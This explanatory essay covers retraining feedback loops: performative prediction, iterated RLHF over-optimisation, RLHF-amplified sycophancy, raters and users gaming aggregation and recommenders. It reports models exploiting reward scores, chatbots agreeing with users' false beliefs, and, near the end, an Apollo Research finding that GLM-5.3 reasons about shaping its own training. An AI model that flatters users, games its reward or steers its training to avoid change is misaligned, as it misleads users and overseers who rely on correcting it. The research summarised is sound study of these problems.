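| Model fitted to the record | Forecast of high-fare demand | Reward model |
| How that model changes the policy | Littlewood's rule | Training to raise the score |
| Next round | The next flight | Raters compare the new answers |

A reward model has no data on answers that the chatbot doesn't write. Suppose raters like answers of about 200 words best, and the first chatbot writes between 50 and 150. Raters usually prefer the longer of two answers, so the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. Training then pushes the chatbot towards 500-word answers, which score very highly even though raters would find them tedious. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for cases like this, where the score keeps rising after the quality it is supposed to measure has begun to fall.

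A second round of comparisons would reveal the problem, because raters would see the long answers and prefer the shorter ones among them. But a reward model fitted to these comparisons alone might give the highest score to the shortest answer, and the next chatbot might reply in a single line. A flexible enough reward model fitted to both rounds could place the best length somewhere in between.

### When retraining settles down

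Perdomo and colleagues proved a theorem about when such swings die out. It applies to prediction models in general and uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data respond. If the model's parameters change by one unit, the data change by at most ε units.
- The smoothness, β, limits how much the data affect the fit. If a record changes by one unit, the slope of the loss (the measure of the model's errors) changes by at most β.
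- The strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. It ensures that the loss has one clear minimum.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single performatively stable model, one that retraining leaves unchanged, wherever the developer starts. After k rounds,

distance to the stable model ≤ (εβ/γ)^k × initial distance.

Two different starting models produce data sets that differ by at most ε times the distance between the models. The models that best fit those data sets differ by at most β/γ times the distance between the sets. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds remove at least 99.9 per cent of the initial distance.

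Retraining can fail if any of the three conditions is not met. The ticket seller that ended up at 200 dollars did not meet the strong convexity condition, because the revenue it expected rose linearly with the price.

A sudden response from the public can also prevent convergence. In a version of one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, an app forecasts the chance of a traffic jam on a road. Drivers avoid the road if the forecast is above 50 per cent, and otherwise take it and cause a jam. If the app forecasts a 0 per cent chance, there is a jam. After being retrained on that day's data, the app forecasts a 100 per cent chance of a jam, so drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. The forecast continues to alternate between 0 and 100 per cent with each retraining.

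No forecast is stable here, because drivers all switch at once. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed in the 1950s that at least one possible forecast will come true if published, provided the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. Retraining may still fail to find such a forecast if the outcome responds too strongly.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every performatively optimal model, meaning one that does best on the data it produces. Here L is the most that the loss can change when a record changes by one unit. So if people barely react to a model, retraining brings the developer close to an optimal one.

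### A stable signal with feedback

The theorem covers only weak feedback. Hardt (2026) examines strong feedback in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. In his example, a website predicts how long people will watch each video. People watch good videos for longer, but they also watch whatever the site displays prominently, and it gives the most prominent spots to videos it predicts people will watch for a long time.

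In the linear model, the average outcome is a stable signal s, which doesn't depend on the prediction, plus b times the last prediction. The developer minimises squared error plus a penalty of λ times the square of the prediction. Retraining then gives

next prediction = (s + b × last prediction) / (1 + λ).

This settles at s/(1 + λ − b) if b lies between −(1 + λ) and 1 + λ. Outside that range it doesn't settle, unless it happens to start at a fixed point. With a signal of 1 and a first prediction of 0, the predictions are:

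| Round | b = 0.5, no penalty | b = 1.5, no penalty | b = 1.5, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 8.13 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 113 | 1.89 |
| Limit | 2 | none | 2 |

With feedback of 0.5, the prediction settles at twice the signal, and the prediction itself causes half of the outcome. With feedback of 1.5, the prediction grows without limit unless the penalty exceeds 0.5. A penalty of 1 again gives twice the signal, but a penalty of 0.6 gives ten times the signal, so the final prediction is a poor guide to the signal's size. The ranking of the videos is more reliable. If they all have the same feedback, a video with twice the signal ends up with twice the prediction.

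This holds even when most of the outcome is feedback. If watch time is a weighted average of quality (10 per cent) and the previous prediction (90 per cent), retraining converges exactly to quality, but it takes 22 rounds to remove 90 per cent of an initial error.

Spiral-down is a borderline case. On Eijken's 60-seat flight, recorded high-fare demand stayed ten below the protection level until it reached zero, which is feedback of exactly 1 with a constant of −10. An airline that set the level using only its latest flight would lower it by ten seats after each flight, and a penalty on high levels would make it fall faster.

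The ranking can also go wrong if feedback differs between items, as Hardt's more general version allows. For example, if an accurate answer has a signal of 3 and feedback of 0.2, and a flattering one has a signal of 2 and feedback of 0.6, then without a penalty the accurate answer settles at 3.75 and the flattering one at 5.

The same equation, without the penalty, applies to yes-or-no outcomes when the developer uses logistic loss, as developers do when fitting Bradley–Terry reward models. Suppose raters would naturally prefer one answer to another 73 per cent of the time, a lead of one point. With feedback of 0.5, the lead settles at two points, and the reward model correctly predicts that 88 per cent of raters will prefer the first answer. This would happen only if raters' tastes followed the current model, perhaps because the raters had grown used to its style.

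A reward model probably affects which answers raters see more than how they judge a given pair. In Hardt's model, a change in what people see does no harm if every item still appears and the model can fit each one separately, because retraining then gives the same result however often each item appears. Real reward models meet neither condition, because a trained chatbot hardly ever writes some kinds of answer and developers fit reward models to a limited number of comparisons.

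### When people respond late

So far, people have reacted fully to each model before the developer retrains. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the data depend on earlier data too. In one of their examples, only a share δ of the data responds to the new model in each round:

new data = (1 − δ) × old data + δ × full response to the new model.

With a signal of 1, feedback of 0.5 and a δ of one fifth, the prediction still settles at 2. But each round closes only a tenth of the remaining distance, compared with half when everyone reacts at once. It takes seven rounds to get halfway. A developer who sees such small changes might think the process has nearly finished.

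Late reactions also make feedback harder to measure. When people react at once, and ignoring the penalty, each change in the prediction is b times the previous change, so Hardt can calculate the feedback, the signal and the stable point from three successive models. In the slow example, each change is 0.9 times the previous one. The same calculation would still give the right stable point, 2, but would put the feedback at 0.9 and the signal at only 0.2. Hardt warns that the ratio of successive changes no longer isolates the feedback when people's response varies over time.

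Memory can also make a stable process unstable. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, the new data equal 1, plus ε times the old data, plus ε times the new model. Retraining sets the new model equal to the old data, so each round multiplies the data by 2ε and adds 1, and the process converges only if ε is below one half. At ε = 0.6 the model grows without limit, whereas without the old-data term it would settle at 2.5.

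A developer could wait for people to adjust to a model before retraining it. Brown and colleagues prove that waiting and retraining every round both converge under similar conditions. When groups of people learn about a new model one after another, the two methods take about the same time, but waiting needs fewer retrainings, so it is better if retraining is expensive.

### Choosing at random among past models

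Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, assume nothing about how people respond. They require the developer to use a no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If the developer then picks at random among all the models it has used, the mixture is performatively stable, meaning that no single model would do noticeably better on the data the mixture produces.

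For example, if the traffic app retrains on every day so far instead of only the last, its forecasts run 0, 100, 50, 67, 50, 60, 50 and 57 per cent, and approach 50. The road jams every other day, and no fixed forecast would have a smaller squared error in the long run.

Finding a single stable model can be much harder. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that, once feedback exceeds the limit in the earlier theorem, the problem is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. They also extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of models, where the guarantee covers the sequence of models the developer used.

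The no-regret methods they apply need a convex loss, which a reward model built from a neural network doesn't have. A stable solution may also be of little use. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases it has the highest possible loss. The ticket price of 200 dollars, at which nobody buys, is one such case.

### Four rounds of simulated RLHF

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop four times in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their chatbot was tiny by current standards, with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. In place of human raters, they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, which could score any answer. This let them see when a chatbot's score from the smaller reward model rose while the gold model's measure of its quality fell.

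In each round, the chatbot wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model picked the winners. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the chatbot on the reward model. They repeated nearly every version eight times with different random seeds, and varied what passed from one round to the next:

| Carried forward | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest, a sample from all rounds, or all of them | Keeping all worked best |
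| Reward models | The latest, or several kinds of average or minimum over all of them | Little difference with the smaller reward models |
| Chatbot | The original, the previous one, or a blend | Restarting from the original worked best |

After one round, over-optimisation was severe, and the chatbot's gold score collapsed below zero once it had moved more than about 200 units of KL from its starting point. By the fourth round, chatbots restarted from the original kept a positive score even at that distance, whichever comparisons the researchers used. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

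Much of the benefit of keeping every comparison probably came from having more data. The fourth reward model learned from four rounds of comparisons instead of one. A model trained on a sample from all the rounds, no larger than a single round's data, did only slightly better than one trained on the latest comparisons alone.

Keeping old data can also slow a developer down. Hardt considers a language model trained each round on a mixture of human text and text from the previous model. If the mixture is half and half, removing 87.5 per cent of the initial error takes three rounds when the developer discards old data, but about 80 when the developer keeps everything (and the first batch is the same size as later ones). Hardt assumes unlimited data in each round, so a larger pool has no benefit. Wolf and colleagues' reward models were short of data, and their gold model never changed its preferences,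 so old comparisons never went out of date. With human raters whose tastes shift, the best choice may lie between discarding all old data and keeping everything.

Continuing from the previous chatbot worked badly because over-optimisation carried over. In the third and fourth rounds, the average gold score of these chatbots didn't rise above zero. Blending the previous chatbot with its own starting point steadily improved results on average, but didn't fix the worst runs. Restarting was safer, but it discarded any useful training the chatbot had received.

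The gold model ranked any given pair of responses the same way in every round, so these experiments contain no feedback through changes in raters' tastes. The remaining over-optimisation came from the reward models' limited data and size, and from how hard the researchers trained the chatbot against them. Real raters could add to it if the chatbot's outputs changed their tastes.

### Small changes in reward, large changes in policy

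Wolf and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as a case of performative prediction. The reward model determines the policy, and the policy determines which answers raters compare. But they argue that the convergence theorem for performative prediction generally doesn't apply, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy.

The formula for that policy makes the problem clear. If training runs to completion, each answer's new probability is proportional to

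old probability × e^(score/τ).

Consider two answers that the chatbot was equally likely to write, and let A score 0.001 more than B. With a τ of 1, the chatbot writes A only very slightly more than half the time. Wolf and colleagues used a τ of 0.0001. At that value, the odds in favour of A are about 22,000 to one, and if retraining then lowers A's score by 0.002, they become 22,000 to one in favour of B. (In practice, developers stop training well before this point.)

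The probability of A changes with the difference in score at a rate of up to 1/(4τ), which is 0.25 when τ is 1 and 2,500 when τ is 0.0001. As τ approaches zero, the chatbot switches between answers as abruptly as the drivers switch roads. A larger τ makes the loop less sensitive, much as λ steadies retraining in Hardt's model, but it also keeps the chatbot closer to its starting point.

The size of the scores therefore matters as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving τ. A reward model that settled at twice the stable signal would rank answers correctly but still change the chatbot's policy too much.

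The theorem's conditions are sufficient for convergence, so retraining may still converge when they don't hold. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, most versions of the loop improved from round to round.

### How training amplifies agreement

If raters always favour a certain kind of answer, that preference is part of the stable signal, and retraining will preserve it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines a preference for answers that agree with the user. It defines sycophancy as agreement with a false belief the user has expressed or implied.

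They use the same formula for the trained policy. Agreement becomes more common if, among the original chatbot's answers, it is positively correlated with e^(score/τ). When every answer either agrees with the user or corrects them, this amounts to

new odds of agreeing = old odds × M₁/M₀,

where M₁ is the average of e^(score/τ) over agreeing answers and M₀ the average over correcting ones.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time, and answers that agree with it score half a point more than answers that correct it. Training with a τ of 1 raises agreement to 29 per cent. A τ of 0.25 raises it to 65 per cent, and a τ of 0.1 to 97 per cent. A chatbot that started by agreeing only 1 per cent of the time would reach 7 per cent at a τ of 0.25. A chatbot that usually gives the right answer before training therefore has some protection.

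When training is strong, a type of answer can become more common even if its average score is lower. If every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3, agreeing answers average only 0.3. Gentle training, with a τ of 2, reduces agreement from 50 to 45 per cent. Stronger training, with a τ of 0.5, favours the few high-scoring answers so heavily that agreement rises to 85 per cent. A developer who tested only gentle training would expect stronger training to reduce agreement too.

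Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in scores to comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer. If the Bradley–Terry model fits raters' choices, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when their average log-odds of winning these comparisons are positive. An agreeing answer can therefore win most comparisons without scoring higher on average. For example, if it wins 60 per cent of the time against nine in ten correcting answers, but only 1 per cent of the time against the rest, it wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall. Its average log-odds are still slightly negative, so the reward model scores correcting answers higher on average.

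To test how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to questions with known answers. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and the researchers scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Because the researchers told the model which side to take, these answers may differ from what a chatbot would write without that instruction.

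The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more answers, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on the prompts with a tilt towards agreement and less often on the others. Over the full set of prompts, a chatbot trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its counterpart without that training.

Shapira and colleagues analyse a single round, but their formula suggests what would happen over repeated rounds. With the same half-point bias and a τ of 0.25, agreement reaches 65 per cent and stays there if the developer restarts from the original chatbot each round. If the developer instead continues from the previous chatbot and measures KL from it, agreement rises from 20 to 65, then 93, then 99 per cent. Continuing from the previous chatbot could therefore be harmful even with a reward model that predicts raters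 perfectly.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the first example it is half a point, which returns the chatbot's rate of agreement to 20 per cent. They haven't tested this smallest penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The developer also needs a program that detects agreement with false beliefs, and a chatbot trained against such a program may learn to exploit its mistakes.

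The bias may also depend on who rates the answers. Raters who share a user's misconception will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If so, a developer could reduce it by having somebody else rate them.

### What a stable reward model guarantees

A stable reward model predicts raters' choices between answers from the chatbot trained on it as well as any other model of the same kind could. But a reward model that correctly learned the half-point bias towards agreement could meet this standard, and its predictions could be right in every round while the chatbot endorsed false beliefs 65 per cent of the time. Stability also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for answers the chatbot has stopped writing. If raters would prefer one of those, the new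 comparisons wouldn't reveal it, just as an airline with no protected seats records no high-fare customers.

Performative optimality wouldn't solve this problem. An airline can define its loss in terms of revenue, so its performatively optimal policy is the one it wants. A reward model's loss measures only errors in predicting raters' judgments, and a developer can reduce those errors by making raters more predictable.

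An example from Perdomo and colleagues, originally about a biased coin, shows the difference. Suppose the chance that raters prefer a certain style is 70 per cent, plus a fifth of the amount by which the predicted chance exceeds 50 per cent. The stable prediction is 75 per cent, and raters then choose the style 75 per cent of the time. The performatively optimal prediction is 83 per cent, and raters then choose the style 77 per cent of the time. This prediction is further from the actual rate but has a smaller squared error, because it makes the raters' choices less evenly split. Neither prediction depends on the quality of the style.

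A developer therefore needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same raters. For code or mathematical proofs, it can run tests or use a proof checker. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a score favoured agreement over accuracy, the fault would be in how the developer specified the check. Advice and opinions often have no such check, so the developer must rely largely on raters' preferences.

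## Raters and users who act with the next model in mind

The raters described so far pick whichever answer they like better. But a rater who knows her choices will help train the next chatbot may have a reason to choose differently, just as a traveller who expects a fare cut has a reason to wait.

### How a rater can exaggerate

Suppose three raters each compare formal answers with chatty ones many times. The developer fits a separate reward model to each rater's choices and averages the three scores. Two raters prefer formal answers by one point, so each picks the formal answer 73 per cent of the time. The third prefers chatty answers by one point. Formal answers lead by a third of a point on average, so the developer trains the chatbot to be formal.

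The third rater can reverse this by picking the chatty answer 95 per cent of the time instead of 73. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that rate to a preference of about three points, so chatty answers now lead by a third of a point. The developer can't tell that she exaggerated, because someone with a preference that strong would make the same choices.

If the developer pools all the choices in one reward model, exaggeration has less effect, because a rater can do no more than pick the same kind of answer every time. The third rater would have to choose the chatty answer almost every time to win. Among 1,000 raters, one rater doing so would change the formal answers' share of wins by less than 0.03 percentage points.

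Pooling can still reward other lies. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that standard RLHF combines preferences in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the other options. Suppose three raters prefer answer A to answer B, two prefer B to A, and all five like answer C least. If they compare every pair equally often, A wins 80 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 70 per cent. The two who prefer B can change the result by picking C over A. A then wins only 60 per cent, and B comes first. Their choices between A and B are still honest, so a developer who checked only those comparisons would find nothing wrong.

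### Methods that one rater can manipulate

A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a chatbot she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening and colleagues studied this property in a model where each answer has measurable features and each rater's score is a weighted sum of them. They proved that two recent methods for combining feedback from raters with different tastes are not strategyproof. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, searches for the chatbot with the highest average score across raters, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates.

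In their example, two raters each care about only one feature, and the feature is different for each. To illustrate, one rater could care only about directness and the other only about warmth, with a chatbot that can write either balanced or blunt answers.

| | Balanced answer | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| First rater's true score (directness only) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
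| Second rater's true score (warmth only) | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| First rater's false score | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the false score | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the developer chooses balanced answers. The first rater does better by pretending to dislike warmth as much as she likes directness. When two answers are equally direct, she favours the colder one, although she doesn't care about warmth. The developer then chooses blunt answers, which she values at 0.75, compared with 0.5 for balanced ones. The second rater gets nothing.

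The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, is designed to maximize the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater. The same lie works on this method if the second rater values directness and warmth equally, because the lie makes the first rater appear to get nothing from balanced answers.

One rater can also ruin the result for everybody else. In a simplified version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, ten raters each value accuracy at 1 point. An eleventh cares only about a brand name, which appears in an inaccurate answer full of bullet points. Nobody cares about bullet points, but he claims to value them at 11 points, so the inaccurate answer wins by 11 points to 10. The lie works only because the method accepts a claim stronger than everyone else's preferences combined. If the developer limited each rater to 2 points, it would fail.

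A cap doesn't make a method strategyproof, however, and fully strategyproof methods can perform badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total score. Their proof uses a 1970s theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either let one rater decide or choose between only two fixed options. Suppose one of ten raters decides, and gives answer A 1 point and answer B 0.99, while the other nine give A nothing and B 1 point each. The chatbot writes A, which scores 1 point in total, although B would have scored 9.99.

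### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids this limit under an extra assumption. The developer estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature, then takes each feature's median weight across raters.

Suppose five raters' weights on warmth are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The developer uses the median, which is 1, and so makes the chatbot warm. If the rater at −2 claims a weight of −200, the average falls from 0.6 to −39, but the median stays at 1. She can move the median only by claiming to like warmth more than the middle rater does, which would push it further from what she wants.

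The extra assumption is that the chatbot can adjust each feature independently. It can't in the example with balanced and blunt answers, where making an answer more direct also makes it less warm. Real answers involve similar trade-offs, such as between detail and brevity.

Even with this assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof. The developer estimates the weights from a limited number of comparisons, and a rater may be able to exploit errors in the estimates. To allow for this, the developer picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. The most a rater can gain by lying is then roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this limit. The comparisons must also cover the full range of answers that a false report could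 lead to, including ones the current chatbot seldom writes.

The method's shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy's answers. Doubling the number of raters reduces the first term by 29 per cent but doubles the second, unless each rater also labels four times as many comparisons. The developer would then need eight times as many comparisons in all.

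The first term reflects the difference between the median and the average. The median doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Suppose six in ten raters give warmth a weight of −1 and the other four give it a weight of 4. The average weight is 1, but the median is −1, so the chatbot becomes cold. Adding raters with the same mix of tastes would not change this. In their proof, Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the median as approaching the average as the number of raters grows, which is reasonable if tastes are spread symmetrically but not if they are as lopsided as in this example.

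Other researchers have proposed paying raters in ways that reward honesty. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical.

### Whether people really do this

People seem to change their behaviour when they know it will train an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 10 dollars and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Each participant responded to 24 offers of between 1 and 6 dollars. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training.

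The participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of 3 dollars or less, by about a third of a standard deviation. They treated higher offers much as the other group did. In a second experiment, people also rejected more unfair offers when only others would face the AI. But rejecting unfair offers cost participants little in these experiments. In the first one, they received 5 per cent of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an offer of 2 dollars cost them less than half a cent on average.

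*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same pattern. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). People who had trained an AI kept up the changed behaviour when they played again, even though the researchers told them their new responses would not train anything. Kool told WashU that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

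Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tried to separate calculation from intuition. Some participants were training an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. Accepting low offers would have earned them the most money, both immediately and later, by teaching the AI to accept low offers from them, but they rejected unfair offers instead.

Like strategic customers, these participants care about what the other side learns, but they don't seem to work out which response would benefit them most. A strategyproof method might therefore do little to change their behaviour, since it works by removing the gain from responding strategically, which they aren't calculating.

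### Users who train their own recommendations

A listener on a music service has a better reason to think ahead than a rater does, because her clicks affect what she hears next. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player to test whether people act on this. They recruited 750 participants and analysed data from 657. Each participant listened to two five-minute sessions of songs chosen at random, so the recommendations could not explain differences in behaviour.

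The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. The table shows the average effects in the second session.

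| What participants heard from the researchers | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| They will get personal recommendations | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |
| Likes and dislikes count more | +2.9 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Listening time counts more | −3.0 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

People who believed that likes counted more rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that listening time counted more. Promising people recommendations also reduced the time they spent listening to each song by nearly a fifth. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to provide the algorithm with more information.

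If participants were trying to get good recommendations, those who expected to receive recommendations should have responded more strongly to information about how the algorithm worked, but they responded about as much as the others. Some participants may just have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because people told about listening time used the like button less even though their instructions didn't mention the button.

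The researchers also asked participants whether they try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them in ordinary life. About 47 per cent gave answers that clearly described doing so. One had liked a song they hated because they wanted more punk music. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, or opened a private browser window. The 47 per cent figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and the question gave examples of strategic behaviour.

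Such behaviour can mislead a platform that compares two algorithms. Suppose listeners give 30 likes to songs from the old algorithm because they enjoy them. They enjoy the new algorithm's songs less and give only 20 likes out of enjoyment, but they add 25 more to steer it towards something better. The platform records 45 likes for the new algorithm and 30 for the old one, so it adopts the worse algorithm. Cen and colleagues warn of this kind of error. As with the shop that alternated its prices, running the test for longer would not correct the mistake.

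Some users try to change what other people see. Of 100 users of recommendation platforms surveyed for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025), 32 said they had clicked on or avoided something for this purpose. One person is unlikely to have much effect, but users have organised campaigns to promote authors and creators they believe an algorithm suppresses.

Fedorova and colleagues modelled a recommender that learns only the strongest patterns in people's choices. If most users like popular books and a minority like niche ones, the recommender may miss the minority's tastes and offer everyone popular books. Some majority users can correct this by pretending to like a niche book. They have to exaggerate enough for the recommender to detect the pattern, but not so much that it mistakes them for minority users.

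The researchers also simulated such a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. Recommendations for the targeted readers improved considerably, and overall accuracy fell very little. But the simulated campaign included 80 per cent of the users who mainly read the most popular books, far more than are likely to join a real one.

### Training raters to fit the model

A developer can also try to change how raters answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short routes.

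Raters can judge a route by the points scored so far or by the quality of the driving. Suppose the vehicle starts seven moves from the goal. In three moves, route A collects two coins but ends ten moves from the goal, while route B collects no coins but ends four moves away. Route A has scored −1 and route B −3, so a rater who adds up the points prefers A. But if the vehicle then drives straight to the goal, A finishes with 39 points and B with 43, so a rater who judges the driving prefers B. A reward model that assumes raters add up the points will learn the wrong values if they are judging the driving.

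Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained one group to add up points and another to judge the driving, and compared both with an untrained group. Each group had ten people, who each labelled 50 pairs. Both kinds of training brought answers significantly closer to the intended rule. Reward models trained on the answers of the group taught to judge the driving also produced near-optimal driving more often. Those trained on the answers of the group taught to add up points performed comparatively poorly, even though that group's answers fitted the reward model's assumptions better.

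The training only partly carried over to a different game. People trained to add up points still did so, but people trained to judge the driving showed no significant effect. The researchers suspect fatigue, because this second group reported more trouble focusing. Rewording the question that raters answer is easier than training them, but it had significant effects only for some rules and settings.

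In these experiments, the researchers had set the value of every coin and move, so they could check whether the learned reward was right, which chatbot developers cannot do. The researchers' method also assumes that raters want to help. Somebody who wants to steer the chatbot could use the training to do so more effectively.

### A model that anticipates its own training

The model in training may also look ahead. Apollo Research, a safety lab, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model that gave the expected answer only to avoid being changed would resemble the buyer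 who refuses a price she can afford so that the seller will misjudge her. Honest raters wouldn't solve this problem, because they would be judging answers the model had chosen to influence its training.

### Which remedies carry over

An airline can avoid spiral-down by modelling how customers choose between fares. A developer could also model how raters exaggerate, but it would have less evidence to use. A buyer who disguises her device still has to decide whether to pay, and the seller can use that decision as some evidence of what the product is worth to her. A rater's choice is often the only evidence of her preference. Podimata likewise distinguishes people who change their features from those who change their labels, the outcomes that a model learns to predict.

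Podimata also distinguishes gaming from improvement. A student can raise her class rank by moving to an easier school or by studying harder. The distinction can be unclear for recommendations. A listener who clicks "like" on jazz songs she finds dull, in the hope of getting better ones, may come to enjoy jazz. A platform that discounted her early clicks as strategic would then be wrong about her taste.

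Random variation carries over better from pricing to AI systems. Sellers can learn from random prices because buyers can't lower them by faking their features. A platform could tell randomly chosen users that their clicks would not affect any recommendations for a month, and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Long-standing users might still act strategically out of habit, since Treiman and colleagues found that people who had changed their behaviour while training an AI kept it up after the training ended. The platform should therefore include new users who have not yet formed the habit. Developers can also show raters randomly chosen answers, including kinds that the chatbot rarely writes. This would fill gaps in the data but wouldn't stop raters from exaggerating.

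A seller can remove customers' reason to wait by promising a constant price. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be a promise never to learn from feedback, which would defeat the purpose of collecting it. The developer can instead commit to a rule for combining feedback, such as taking the median, and still learn from it. But raters can't easily check that the developer follows the rule, whereas regular passengers can see whether an airline has cut its fares.

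A platform could also promise to learn only from likes and use listening time just to check the results. In Cen and colleagues' experiment, people who believed that likes counted more varied their listening time less from song to song, which suggests they were no longer using it as a signal. The evidence is weak because the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The platform would also have to keep its promise, because users would have a reason to manipulate listening time again if it began to affect recommendations.

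Airlines can get independent data by assigning routes to a pricing rule at random, and a developer can get it by recruiting raters who have no stake in the chatbot and have never used it. Such people become harder to find as chatbots spread, and they may know too little about a specialist's work to judge answers to her questions.

### Where the comparison fails

Pricing models usually assume that a customer's value for a seat is fixed. A traveller who would pay 200 dollars may wait for a fare of 150, but the trip is still worth 200 to her. Using an AI system, however, can change the judgements that developers hope to learn from. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports experiments in which people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves.

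The change can outlast the interaction. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people classified images in a simulated medical test with help from a biased AI. They could do the task well without help, and the AI's errors were noticeable, yet they kept making the same kind of error after the AI stopped helping.

This makes it harder to say what the developer should aim for. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer frank advice to flattery before they use a chatbot, and 40 per cent do after a year of using a flattering one. Better data would make both figures more accurate, but the developer, unlike an airline that wants to maximise revenue, would still have to decide which one to follow.

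A seller can also see from its revenue that something is wrong even when its forecast is accurate, as on Eijken's 60-seat flight. A reward model has no equivalent of revenue. A developer can count subscriptions, but people may also pay for a chatbot because it flatters them.

Buyers and sellers want different prices, so a strategic customer usually gains at the seller's expense. A listener and a music service, however, often both want her to hear songs she likes. Her strategic clicks may help the service if it understands them, and some of Cen and colleagues' participants said they were trying to help the algorithm. Platforms could encourage this by giving users a direct way to say what they want more of, so they don't have to click "like" on songs they hate.

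A traveller who waits for a fare cut saves money whatever other travellers do, but a rater who exaggerates in a group of 1,000 usually has little effect on the chatbot and may never use it. Strategic behaviour is therefore more likely to distort the results when a system learns separately about each user, when a few specialists rate the answers, or when many people coordinate. In 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.
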